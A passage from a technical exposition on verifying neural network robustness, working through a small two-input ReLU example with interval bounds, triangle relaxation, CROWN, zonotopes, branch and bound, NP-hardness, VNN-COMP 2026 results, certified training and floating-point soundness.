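The constants 1.3 and 0.3 come from the range of $a_2$, so the solver needs that range beforehand. Using one very large constant for every unit, as Katz and colleagues did for comparison, would keep the encoding exact but loosen the solver's first lower bound on the margin. Solvers usually get this bound by letting $\delta$ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program, a minimisation with linear inequalities that computers solve quickly. In the example, the constants 1.3 and 0.3 give a first lower bound of $-0.05$. If both were 10, it would be $-4.65$, and in a larger network such loose bounds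 lead to much more searching. The verifier MIPVerify, as Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe it, therefore starts with crude ranges that are quick to compute and tightens them only where this can improve the encoding.

Katz and colleagues took a third approach with Reluplex, a solver they built for networks that help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. It extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex moves from one trial assignment of values to another and repairs any value that lies outside its limits. Reluplex also lets a trial assignment temporarily break the rule $h = \text{ReLU}(a)$. In the example, it might reach $x_1 = 0.6$, $x_2 = 0.1$, $h_1 = 0.7$ and $h_2 = 0.65$. The margin is then $-0.05$, which satisfies the query's condition $m \le 0$, but $h_2$ should be 0.5 because $a_2$ is 0.5. Correcting $h_2$ raises the margin to 0.1, which violates the condition.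 After a set number of failed repairs on the same unit, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit active and one with it inactive.

This "splitting on demand" avoids many of the $2^n$ combinations, because the search often ends before most units need a split. The method is also complete, because in the worst case Reluplex splits on every unit, and each resulting case is a linear program that simplex can decide in finitely many steps.

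### Interval propagation

The fastest way to get a lower bound is to carry a range for each quantity through the network. Suppose the inputs to a layer have midpoints $\mu$ and can each move up or down by at most the amounts in $r$, and the layer computes $Wx + b$. The outputs then have midpoints $W\mu + b$ and can move by at most $|W|r$, where $|W|$ is $W$ with each entry replaced by its absolute value. A ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so the verifier gets the new range by applying the ReLU to both ends of the old one.

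In the example, the sums have midpoints 1.5 and 0.5 and can move by 0.8. The steps are:

$$a_1 \in [0.7,\ 2.3], \qquad a_2 \in [-0.3,\ 1.3],$$
$$h_1 \in [0.7,\ 2.3], \qquad h_2 \in [0,\ 1.3],$$
$$m \ge 0.7 - 1.3 - 0.1 = -0.7.$$

The bound is below zero and no input tried so far has failed, so the result is inconclusive. The calculation combined the smallest $h_1$, which needs $x_1 = 0.6$, with the largest $h_2$, which needs $x_1 = 1.4$, but no single input can have both values of $x_1$. The sums equal 0.7 and 1.3 only at $(1, -0.3)$, which lies outside the square.

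Durand gives a minimal case of this dependency problem. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts $x - x$ between $-1$ and 1, although it is always 0. He also shows how the error grows from layer to layer. If a calculation turns a square by 45 degrees, interval arithmetic encloses the tilted square in an upright one that is $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide. After eight such turns, the original square is back in place, but the enclosing square is 16 times as wide as the original. The first layer of the example combines such a turn with a stretch, which maps the region to a diamond. The ranges for $a_1$ and $a_2$ describe a square with twice the diamond's area.

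Interval propagation takes little more computation than running the network, which makes it useful for training networks whose robustness is easy to prove. Durand considers its bounds too imprecise for practical verification of networks trained in the usual way.

### Linear bounds

Linear bounds avoid part of this loss by recording how each quantity depends on the earlier ones. The first unit of the example is always active, so $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ holds exactly. For the second, the verifier needs straight lines above and below the bent graph of the ReLU. When the input of a unit ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, the best upper line joins the ends of the graph:

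$$\text{ReLU}(a) \le \frac{u\,(a - l)}{u - l}.$$

Together with the lower limits $h \ge 0$ and $h \ge a$, this line forms a triangle, and researchers call the method the triangle relaxation. It is also what remains of the mixed-integer encoding when $\delta$ may take any value between 0 and 1. For $h_2$, with $l = -0.3$ and $u = 1.3$, the upper line is

$$h_2 \le \frac{1.3\,(a_2 + 0.3)}{1.6} = 0.8125\,(x_1 - x_2) + 0.24375.$$

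The margin falls when $h_2$ rises, so the verifier substitutes the upper line:

$$m \ge (x_1 + x_2) - 0.8125\,(x_1 - x_2) - 0.24375 - 0.1 = 0.1875\,x_1 + 1.8125\,x_2 - 0.34375.$$

Both coefficients are positive, so the right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are smallest, at $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.1$:

$$m \ge 0.1125 + 0.18125 - 0.34375 = -0.05.$$

This is much better than $-0.7$ but still inconclusive. At the point $(0.6, 0.1)$, the line allows $h_2$ to be 0.65, but the real unit returns 0.5 and the real margin is 0.1. The point is a false alarm of the kind Meng and colleagues describe.

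CROWN, a family of verifiers, organises this calculation for deep networks. It starts from the margin and works backwards, replacing each unit's output with a line in terms of its input, and each input with the weighted sum that produced it. If a unit has a negative coefficient, CROWN substitutes its upper line, and if the coefficient is positive, its lower line. At the end it has one linear expression $q^\top x + d$ in the original inputs, where $q$ lists the coefficients. Its smallest value over an $L_\infty$ ball follows from a formula, without any solver:

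$$\min_{\|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon} (q^\top x + d) = q^\top x_0 + d - \epsilon \sum_i |q_i|.$$

In the example this is again $0.75 - 0.4 \times 2 = -0.05$. A deep network takes more work, because the verifier needs the input range of each unit in a layer before it can draw the lines for that layer. It calculates these ranges layer by layer.

The lower line can be any line $h = \alpha a$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, since all of these lie on or below the ReLU. The best slope depends on the rest of the network. For example, if $m$ were an input to a further layer, a verifier would also need an upper bound on the margin over the square. Substituting $h_2 \ge \alpha(x_1 - x_2)$ gives an upper bound of $2.2 - 0.5\alpha$, which is 2.2 when $\alpha = 0$ and 1.7, the true maximum, when $\alpha = 1$. Every choice of $\alpha$ in this range gives a valid bound, so a verifier can adjust the slopes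 to tighten the result without risking a false proof.

### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation is a general theory for analysing programs by running them on sets of values instead of single values. Interval propagation and linear bounds are both examples of it. The designer chooses a kind of shape, called an abstract domain, to enclose the sets. For each operation in the network, a rule called an abstract transformer takes one shape and produces another that contains every possible result. The verifier applies these rules layer by layer and checks whether the last shape lies inside the acceptable set. The analysis is sound if every transformer is sound.

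Kwiatkowska and Zhang list three common domains in order of increasing precision: intervals, zonotopes and polytopes. A zonotope describes every quantity as a midpoint plus multiples of shared variables that each range from $-1$ to 1. For the example, $x_1 = 1 + 0.4e_1$ and $x_2 = 0.5 + 0.4e_2$. The sums are then

$$a_1 = 1.5 + 0.4e_1 + 0.4e_2, \qquad a_2 = 0.5 + 0.4e_1 - 0.4e_2.$$

Because $e_1$ and $e_2$ appear in both, the zonotope records that the two sums depend on the same inputs. Linear layers introduce no error. At an unstable ReLU, the usual transformer encloses the graph between two parallel lines and adds a new variable for the gap between them. For $h_2$ the lines have the slope 0.8125, and the result is

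$$h_2 = 0.528 + 0.325e_1 - 0.325e_2 + 0.122e_3.$$

Subtracting this and 0.1 from $h_1$ gives $m = 0.872 + 0.075e_1 + 0.725e_2 - 0.122e_3$, so the margin lies between $-0.05$ and 1.79. The lower end matches the triangle relaxation because both use the same upper line. The upper end is slightly above the true maximum of 1.7 because the lower of the two parallel lines runs below the ReLU for part of the range.

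A polytope can have any number of flat faces, so it fits more closely but takes more computation. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* calls methods based on abstract domains approximate verification and contrasts them with complete methods, which solve exact constraints.

### Branch and bound

When a bound is inconclusive, the verifier can split the problem into parts, bound each part separately, and split again wherever the bound is still below zero. The parts together cover the whole region, so a positive bound on every part proves the property. Researchers call this method branch and bound.

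In the example, the natural split is on the sign of $x_1 - x_2$, which decides whether the second unit is active. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$ and

$$m = (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) - 0.1 = 2x_2 - 0.1 \ge 2 \times 0.1 - 0.1 = 0.1.$$

If $x_1 \le x_2$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $m = x_1 + x_2 - 0.1$. Here $x_1$ is at least 0.6, so $x_2$ is too, and

$$m \ge 0.6 + 0.6 - 0.1 = 1.1.$$

Both bounds are positive, so the network is robust over the whole square. The smallest margin is exactly 0.1, and it occurs wherever $x_2 = 0.1$.

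The same calculation gives the critical epsilon. If each input may move by $\epsilon$, the smallest value of $x_2$ is $0.5 - \epsilon$, so the smallest margin is $2(0.5 - \epsilon) - 0.1 = 0.9 - 2\epsilon$, which reaches zero at the critical value $\epsilon = 0.45$. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the region contains the counterexample $(1, 0)$, where both units output 1 and the margin is $-0.1$. Repeating the other two calculations with $\epsilon$ in place of 0.4 shows how much of the true robustness each method can prove.

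| Method | Lower bound at $\epsilon = 0.4$ | Lower bound for $\epsilon$ between 0.25 and 0.5 | Proves robustness for every $\epsilon$ below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | $-0.7$ | $0.9 - 4\epsilon$ | 0.225 |
| Triangle relaxation | $-0.05$ | $1.15 - 3\epsilon$ | 0.383 |
| Triangle relaxation with one split | 0.1 | $0.9 - 2\epsilon$ | 0.45 |

(The interval formula also holds for smaller values of $\epsilon$. Up to 0.25 both units are always active, and the triangle relaxation is exact without a split.)

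A verifier can also divide the input region. Cutting the square at $x_2 = 0.5$ settles the example in one step, because the triangle relaxation gives 0.1 for the lower half and 0.7 for the upper. Cutting it at $x_1 = 1$ gives 0.1 for the right half but exactly 0 for the left, which must then be cut again. Choosing a good split saves work, and much of the research on branch and bound is about rules for choosing one. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe one such rule, BaBSR, which scores each undecided unit by estimating how much splitting on it would improve the bound. Splitting the input suits networks with few inputs, such as aircraft controllers, but for an image of 10,000 pixels, cutting every pixel's range once would produce $2^{10{,}000}$ parts.

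The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN combines branch and bound with fast linear bounds. The alpha in its name refers to the adjustable slopes of the lower lines. The beta refers to a second set of adjustable numbers, which carry the information gained from each split. In the half of the example where $x_1 \le x_2$, the formula for a linear expression over a box would ignore that condition and let $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.1$. It would give $m \ge 0.6$. To use the condition, the verifier adds a multiple of $x_1 - x_2$, which is never positive in this half:

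$$m \ge x_1 + x_2 - 0.1 + \beta\,(x_1 - x_2), \qquad \beta \ge 0.$$

For $\beta$ up to 1, the smallest value over the square is $0.6 + 0.5\beta$. At $\beta = 1$ this is 1.1, the exact answer for this half. As with $\alpha$, any permitted value of $\beta$ gives a valid bound, so the verifier can adjust $\beta$ in small steps to improve the bound and stop as soon as it is positive. These steps use the same operations as training a network, and graphics processors can carry them out for many parts of the problem at once.

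Some methods work backwards from the output to calculate the preimage, the set of inputs that lead to an acceptable output. In the example, the margin is positive where $x_2 > 0.05$ if $x_1 \ge x_2$, and where $x_1 + x_2 > 0.1$ if $x_1 \le x_2$. The edge of this set nearest the nominal input is the line $x_2 = 0.05$, which is 0.45 away, so the critical epsilon is 0.45. An exact preimage has one piece for each possible combination of active and inactive units, and the number of pieces can grow as fast as the number of cases in an exact encoding. Kwiatkowska and Zhang therefore also describe methods that approximate the preimage, which can show what proportion of a region is provably safe.

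### Why exact verification is hard

Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a ReLU network can produce a given kind of output is NP-complete. If an algorithm could always solve an NP-complete problem in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, thousands of other problems with no known algorithm that fast could be solved that quickly too. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

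The argument shows that a network can represent a known hard problem, 3-SAT. This concerns lists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the letters makes every clause true. Let each letter be an input to the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not C" becomes $1 - C$, and the clause becomes

$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}\big(1 - A - B - (1 - C)\big).$$

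This equals 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the values of all the clauses, and the formula has a solution if the total can equal the number of clauses.

Inputs to a network can also lie between 0 and 1, however, and a clause whose three parts each equal $1/3$ has the value 1 as well. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs with an extra piece of network for each letter $x$, which computes

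$$g(x) = \text{ReLU}(\eta - x) + \text{ReLU}(x - 1 + \eta)$$

for a small number $\eta$, and they required $g(x)$ to lie between 0 and $\eta$. But $g(0.5)$ is 0, so the requirement lets through the very inputs it was meant to exclude. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that this part of the proof fails and repaired it, as Katz and colleagues had done separately in a longer version of their article. One repair is to require $g(x) = \eta$, which holds only at 0 and 1.

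With this repair, the whole problem fits into a single robustness question. Take a formula with $p$ letters and $k$ clauses, let every input range from 0 to 1, and define the margin as

$$m = (k + p\eta) - \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} y_i + \sum_{j=1}^{p} g(x_j)\Big).$$

No $y_i$ exceeds 1 and no $g(x_j)$ exceeds $\eta$, so the margin is never negative. It reaches zero only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The margin is therefore positive throughout the region exactly when the formula has no solution. The region is an $L_\infty$ ball of radius 0.5 around the point whose coordinates are all 0.5, so a fast and complete verifier for norm balls would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

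Sälzer and Lange showed that verification is already hard for much simpler networks, including those with a single hidden layer and one output, and those whose weights and biases take only one negative value, zero and one positive value. The construction often uses identity units, which pass their input on unchanged, but *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) shows that two ReLUs can replace each of them, since $a = \text{ReLU}(a) - \text{ReLU}(-a)$. If a network contains only identity units, the problem reduces to linear programming, which is easy.

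Verification is hard because of the combinations of active and inactive units. Given a choice of which units are active, a linear program can quickly check whether a counterexample with that pattern exists. The original proof had a second gap: Katz and colleagues proposed guessing a counterexample and checking it, but did not show that its coordinates can always be written down briefly. Sälzer and Lange repaired this by guessing the pattern instead. Because the linear program checks each pattern quickly, verification also takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs there are.

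A violation of robustness therefore always has short evidence, consisting of a pattern of active units and the margin that fails. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, proves this for several definitions of robustness when the region is an $L_\infty$ or $L_1$ ball (the $L_1$ norm adds up the sizes of the changes). Nobody knows whether robustness itself always has equally short evidence. A branch-and-bound proof may have to list bounds for an enormous number of parts. Wurm's argument does not extend to $L_2$ balls, because their curved boundary requires quadratic conditions instead of linear ones.

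These results concern the worst case, and a network trained to recognise traffic signs need not resemble an encoded 3-SAT formula. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues found that Reluplex could ignore many of the units, which made the search much smaller. But if P ≠ NP, as is usually assumed, no complete verifier can be fast for every network.

### Limits of relaxing one unit at a time

Incomplete verifiers avoid the exponential search but have a different limit. The triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the graph of an unstable ReLU. (A shape is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.) In the example, the unit can have the input $-0.3$ and the output 0, or the input 1.3 and the output 1.3. Any convex shape that contains these two points must also contain the point halfway between them, with input 0.5 and output 0.65, which produced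 the false alarm. A method that encloses $h_2$ in a convex shape using only its summed input $a_2$ therefore cannot improve on $-0.05$.

Researchers call this the convex relaxation barrier. Errors accumulate in a deep network because the false values that the triangles allow in one layer widen the ranges in the next, and wider ranges produce larger triangles. A negative bound from such a method may therefore be due more to these errors than to a weakness in the network.

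One way past the barrier is to relate a unit's output to its separate inputs. For every input in the square, the second unit also satisfies

$$h_2 \le x_1 - 0.625\,x_2 - 0.0375.$$

This inequality holds throughout the region because it holds at all four corners, and the ReLU of a linear expression never rises above a plane that is on or above it at every corner. Substituting it gives $m \ge 1.625\,x_2 - 0.0625$, which is at least 0.1, so a single extra inequality proves the property without any split. At the corner $(0.6, 0.1)$, it allows only the true value $h_2 = 0.5$, whereas the triangle gives the same bounds for every input with $x_1 - x_2 = 0.5$. The number of such inequalities grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a unit, so a verifier has to search for the useful ones.

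A verifier can also consider several units together. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* describes each unit by quadratic inequalities and adds others that link units, even across layers. These links can use the fact that all the units apply the same function. In the example, $x_2$ is always positive, so $a_1 > a_2$, and since a ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, $h_1 \ge h_2$. This alone gives $m \ge -0.1$, a much tighter bound than intervals give. The resulting problem is a semidefinite program, which takes more computation to solve than a linear one, but the user can speed it up by including fewer kinds of constraint.

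### Attention layers

Language models and many recent image classifiers are transformers, which rely on attention layers. An attention layer receives a list of vectors, one for each word or image patch, and replaces each with a weighted average over the whole list. From each vector it computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. For a given query, the weights and the output are

$$w_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_j}}{\sum_i e^{q \cdot k_i}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j w_j v_j.$$

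The first difficulty is multiplication. In the networks discussed so far, each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, which is a linear operation. Attention multiplies queries by keys, and attention weights by values, all of which change with the input. Suppose a query and a key are single numbers between $-1$ and 1 that always equal each other. Their product is a square and cannot be negative, but interval arithmetic puts it between $-1$ and 1. Linear bounds help less than they do for a ReLU. If two numbers vary independently over ranges of widths $s$ and $t$, even the smallest convex shape around their product allows errors of up to $st/4$. Doubling both ranges therefore quadruples the largest error, whereas doubling a ReLU's input range only doubles the height of its triangle.

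The division and exponentials used to compute the weights loosen the bounds further. The weights add up to 1, so if two positions have the value 1, their weighted average is 1 whatever the weights are. A verifier that uses only the range of each weight, say 0.3 to 0.7, will put the average between 0.6 and 1.4. To keep the bound tight, it has to track the relation between the weights as well as their ranges. Every weight depends on every position in the list, so a change to one word can affect all the outputs of the layer, and the next layer's products are then computed from the looser ranges.

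Branch and bound is also less effective for products and exponentials. Splitting on the sign of a ReLU's input makes the unit exactly linear on each side. Products and exponentials have no linear pieces, so each split reduces the error without removing it, and the verifier may need many splits to achieve what one achieves for a ReLU. These functions also can't be encoded exactly with on-off switches. Wurm notes that allowing functions like the exponential may make exact verification as hard as deciding which statements about real numbers and exponentials are true, and mathematicians do not know whether any algorithm can do that.

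## What proofs have shown, and where a proof can be wrong

Researchers compare verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each task, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers ran all the verifiers on rented machines of equal cost, and most teams chose a machine with one graphics processor.

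The main track had 3,373 instances in 24 groups, called benchmarks. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, runs a standard attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting. It solved 1,551, so nearly half of all instances do not need branch and bound.

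The table shows how alpha-beta-CROWN did on seven of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
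| VGGNet16, photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex for the collision avoidance networks. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 checks within two minutes each. The sentence classifiers come from Casadio and colleagues, who could not prove robustness for many of their boxes around sentences. In the competition, 662 of 1,080 such boxes contained a vector that the classifier misclassifies. This suggests that most of the proofs were missing because the classifiers were not robust in those boxes, rather than because the verifiers were weak, although many of those vectors may not correspond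 to any sentence.

The number of parameters in a network does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 has 138 million parameters, but some of its instances allow only one pixel to change, which keeps the bounds tight. Some image generators in another benchmark have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and alpha-beta-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 instances.

Even very small transformers remain hard to verify. The two in the competition had two or three layers, and their designers had replaced the standard layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is linear once training ends. At $\epsilon = 1/255$, alpha-beta-CROWN still left 77 of 200 instances unresolved. Binarised networks, which restrict weights or activations to $+1$ and $-1$ to save energy, were even harder to prove robust, and no tool proved a single instance. The main track contained no large language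 model. The benchmark of sentence classifiers checks a small network that receives vectors from a much larger language model, but the proof does not cover the larger model.

These success rates do not carry over to ordinary test images. For the two photograph benchmarks and the transformers, the proposers had removed the images that a simple method could prove robust. For the transformers, they had also removed the images on which an attack succeeded.

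### Training for provable robustness

Bounds tend to be loose for networks trained only for accuracy. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the scores at the nominal input favour the wrong class. Certified training instead computes the loss from lower bounds on the margin over the whole perturbation region, usually with interval propagation.

The small network in the previous section had a true smallest margin of 0.1, but interval propagation gave a lower bound of $-0.7$. Certified training would treat this network as wrong and change its parameters until the bound rose. It could do so by shrinking weights or by making more units always active or always inactive. Both changes tighten the bounds but also restrict what the network can compute, and accuracy on unaltered images falls.

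A compromise called MTL-IBP mixes two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - \lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{interval}}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

The first is the loss at an altered input found by an attack, which is too optimistic because a worse input may exist. The second uses the interval bound and is too pessimistic. A smaller $\lambda$ usually gives better accuracy but leaves more work to the verifier.

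Konstantin Kaulen used this method to train networks for a competition benchmark, and describes them as state of the art. He checked each network on 10,000 test images with the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. The results below are for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust.

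| $L_\infty$ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At a radius of 8/255, the better network is proved robust on just over a third of the images, and it misclassifies 43 per cent of the unaltered images. Networks trained only for accuracy classify well over 90 per cent correctly. A faster verifier would hardly help at this radius, because certified accuracy would reach only 36.83 per cent even if every timeout became a proof.

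At 2/255, the verifier matters more. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but its true robust accuracy is between 60.28 and 74.61 per cent, while the narrower network's is between 66.04 and 72.62 per cent, so nobody can yet tell which is more robust. The competition used 60 cases from this work, some harder and some easier, and alpha-beta-CROWN solved 38.

### Networks with a bound built in

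A network's Lipschitz constant $K$ limits how fast its outputs can change. If the input moves by a distance of $\epsilon$, the list of scores moves by at most $K\epsilon$. With $L_2$ distance, the gap between two scores then changes by at most $\sqrt{2}K\epsilon$, which happens when one falls and the other rises by the same amount. The classification is therefore robust within $\epsilon$ if

$$f_c(x_0) - \max_{j \neq c} f_j(x_0) > \sqrt{2}\,K\epsilon.$$

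Checking this takes one run of the network, whatever its size. The hard part is building an accurate network with a small, known $K$. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses layers that each have a constant of 1, so the whole network does too. Many of these layers multiply by orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without stretching it. Others replace the usual convolutions by shifting parts of the image sideways.

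Hu and colleagues report that the design scales to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, which makes these networks much larger than any in the competition. At $\epsilon = 1$, they claim certified accuracy up to 8 percentage points higher than that of earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks. The proof covers only properties that a Lipschitz constant can express. The result cannot be compared with the 35.49 per cent on CIFAR-10 because the images and the measure of distance both differ.

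A radius of 1 allows only a small change in brightness. If the change is spread equally over an image of 150,528 values between 0 and 1, each value changes by about 0.0026, or two thirds of one of the 255 brightness steps.

### What another random seed changes

Training usually starts from random parameters and presents the examples in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* examines how much certified robustness depends on the seed. The researchers trained ten small networks on MNIST digits, each with a different seed, and stopped each at 99.4 per cent test accuracy. They trained another ten to detect frost in images of Mars, stopping at 84 per cent. None of the twenty networks had certified training. The researchers ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 100 test images for each network, allowing five minutes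 per image.

On MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.007$, the verifier proved robustness for an average of 54.3 images per network, with a standard deviation of 28.9. The best and worst of the ten networks differed by 83 images, although the standard deviation of the networks' accuracy was only 0.057 percentage points. The choice of $\epsilon$ contributed to this spread. The average fell from 81.6 images at $\epsilon = 0.006$ to 22.3 at $\epsilon = 0.008$, so a small difference in typical critical epsilon made a large difference to the count. All ten networks would have scored close to 100 at a much smaller $\epsilon$ and close to 0 at a much larger one.

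The evidence from the Mars images is weaker. At five of the six radii, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 images. Even if every network had the same underlying probability of success, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of 4 to 5 in counts out of 100 images. The spread clearly exceeded this only at $\epsilon = 0.0009$, where the standard deviation was 11.8.

The researchers compare these figures with 11 papers on certified robustness, including *LipNeXt*. The largest gains these papers report range from 2 to 10 percentage points. None of the papers reports a confidence interval, and the researchers conclude that the gains are unconvincing. The comparison is indirect, because networks with certified training may vary less from seed to seed. Still, a gain of a few points from a single training run is weak evidence that a method is better.

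A proof about one network stays valid because the network's parameters are fixed. It does not carry over to the next version, even one retrained on the same data to the same accuracy, so engineers have to run the verifier again. They might also train ten networks and keep the one with the most proofs. The researchers call this unsound because it treats the random seed as a setting to tune. The selection inflates the reported share of robust images, though the individual proofs still hold. A fresh set of images gives a fairer share. When the researchers split the 100 images into halves, the networks that did well on one half of the MNIST images also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.966. On the Mars images, the correlation was as low as 0.311.

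### When a verifier gives the wrong answer

A verifier is a large program and can contain bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one. But the organisers usually do not know the right answer, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty in the main track. Agate had 955, largely because a late bug corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and alpha-beta-CROWN one. These totals combine false answers with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they don't show how many proofs were false. They also exclude false proofs that no other tool exposed.

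SobolBox has earned points for proofs that its developer describes as unsound. It samples the network, searches for extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if the outputs it found rule out a violation. On the benchmark of image generators, it received two penalties but also credit for nine proofs, one more than any other tool.

On the small transformers, a tool called ACT received credit for all 200 instances, while the winner received credit for 123. ACT's result may be correct, but this benchmark is a poor test of that because its proposers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples. They warn that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers.

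Two other benchmarks address this problem by fixing the correct answer in advance. SAT ReLU encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas as networks, using an encoding much like the one in the proof that verification is hard. Half of the formulas have a solution. Four tools answered all 100 correctly, within time limits that averaged 100 seconds. This does not contradict the hardness proof, which concerns how the time grows with the size of the problem, because these formulas had at most 100 variables.

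SoundnessBench contains planted counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find. These attacks usually start at a random point in the region and repeatedly move in the direction that lowers the margin, so they can miss a small pocket of errors if the margin does not fall on the way to it. A tool that claims to prove robustness for a region with a planted counterexample has a fault, even if no competing tool can find the counterexample. Alpha-beta-CROWN found 45 of the counterexamples and received its only penalty here, while NeuralSAT found 13 and received eight penalties. SuperSimple, which relies on a standard attack, found none.

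### Rounding errors

A verifier can also certify a false claim without any bug in its algorithm, because most verification methods assume exact real-number arithmetic, whereas computers store numbers with limited precision. The common 32-bit floating-point format keeps 24 significant binary digits. Just above $2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$, it can represent only every second whole number, and the computer rounds anything in between.

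Suppose a network has one input $x$ between 0.6 and 0.9, and computes

$$h = \text{ReLU}(x + 2^{24}), \qquad g = \text{ReLU}(h - 2^{24}), \qquad m = g - 0.5.$$

In real arithmetic, the two large terms cancel, so $m = x - 0.5$. The margin is at least 0.1, and a correct verifier proves the network robust. In 32-bit arithmetic, $x + 2^{24}$ rounds to $2^{24}$, so $g = 0$ and $m = -0.5$, and the deployed network is wrong on every input in the region.

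Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such weights, but a dishonest supplier could insert them. In ordinary networks the errors are much smaller and matter mainly when the proved margin is close to zero.

The order of operations also affects the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, $(2^{24} + 1) + 1$ gives $2^{24}$, because rounding removes each 1 in turn, while $2^{24} + (1 + 1)$ gives $2^{24} + 2$. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and add them in parallel, and different chips and software libraries split them differently. Two machines can therefore compute slightly different scores from the same network and image. The verifier usually computes its bounds in floating point too, so rounding can turn a true lower bound of $-0.0000001$ into a positive number.

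*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* reports that in 2021 Jia and Rinard published an algorithm that efficiently finds counterexamples to false robustness claims, and a way to construct networks that exploit incomplete verifiers. It also reports that 3 per cent of verifiers' verdicts were wrong on a benchmark that Manino and colleagues built in 2025 to target floating-point errors, and that in the 2025 competition the same verification could give different results on different hardware.

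The competition changed its rules for this reason. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance. One tool could prove a property while another refuted it with an input just outside the region, and both would count as correct. In 2026 the input had to lie exactly inside the region, and the organisers computed its output with one fixed version of a standard program. If the output missed the failure condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that in borderline cases the verdict still depends on the program that runs the network.

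### Validated arithmetic, proof checking and deployed code

Validated arithmetic makes a verifier round in the safe direction. Whenever it calculates a range, it rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the range always contains the exact result. To cover the deployed network as well, it must add an allowance for that network's own rounding. If a unit adds $n$ products $w_i x_i$ in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about

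$$n \times 2^{-24} \times \sum_i |w_i x_i|,$$

whatever the order of addition, provided that no number is too large or too small for the format. For 10,000 products whose sizes add up to 100, this is about 0.06. If they produce the margin itself, a proof that the margin exceeds 0.1 survives the allowance, but a proof that it exceeds 0.01 does not. In earlier layers, the verifier has to carry the allowance forward through the rest of the network.

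The actual error is usually far smaller, so this approach rejects many claims that are true. It also takes more computation. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the competition, claim floating-point soundness for calculations on ordinary processors. The claim does not cover calculations on graphics processors, which PyRAT also uses to handle large networks.

Proof checking removes the need to trust the verifier. The verifier writes down its reasons, and a much simpler program checks them. The two-input network of the previous section, with $x_1 \ge 0.6$ and $x_2 \ge 0.1$, needs only a few lines. The verifier assumes that a counterexample exists, so $m \le 0$, and derives a contradiction in each case of the split. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the margin is $2x_2 - 0.1$. Adding twice the inequality $0.1 - x_2 \le 0$ gives

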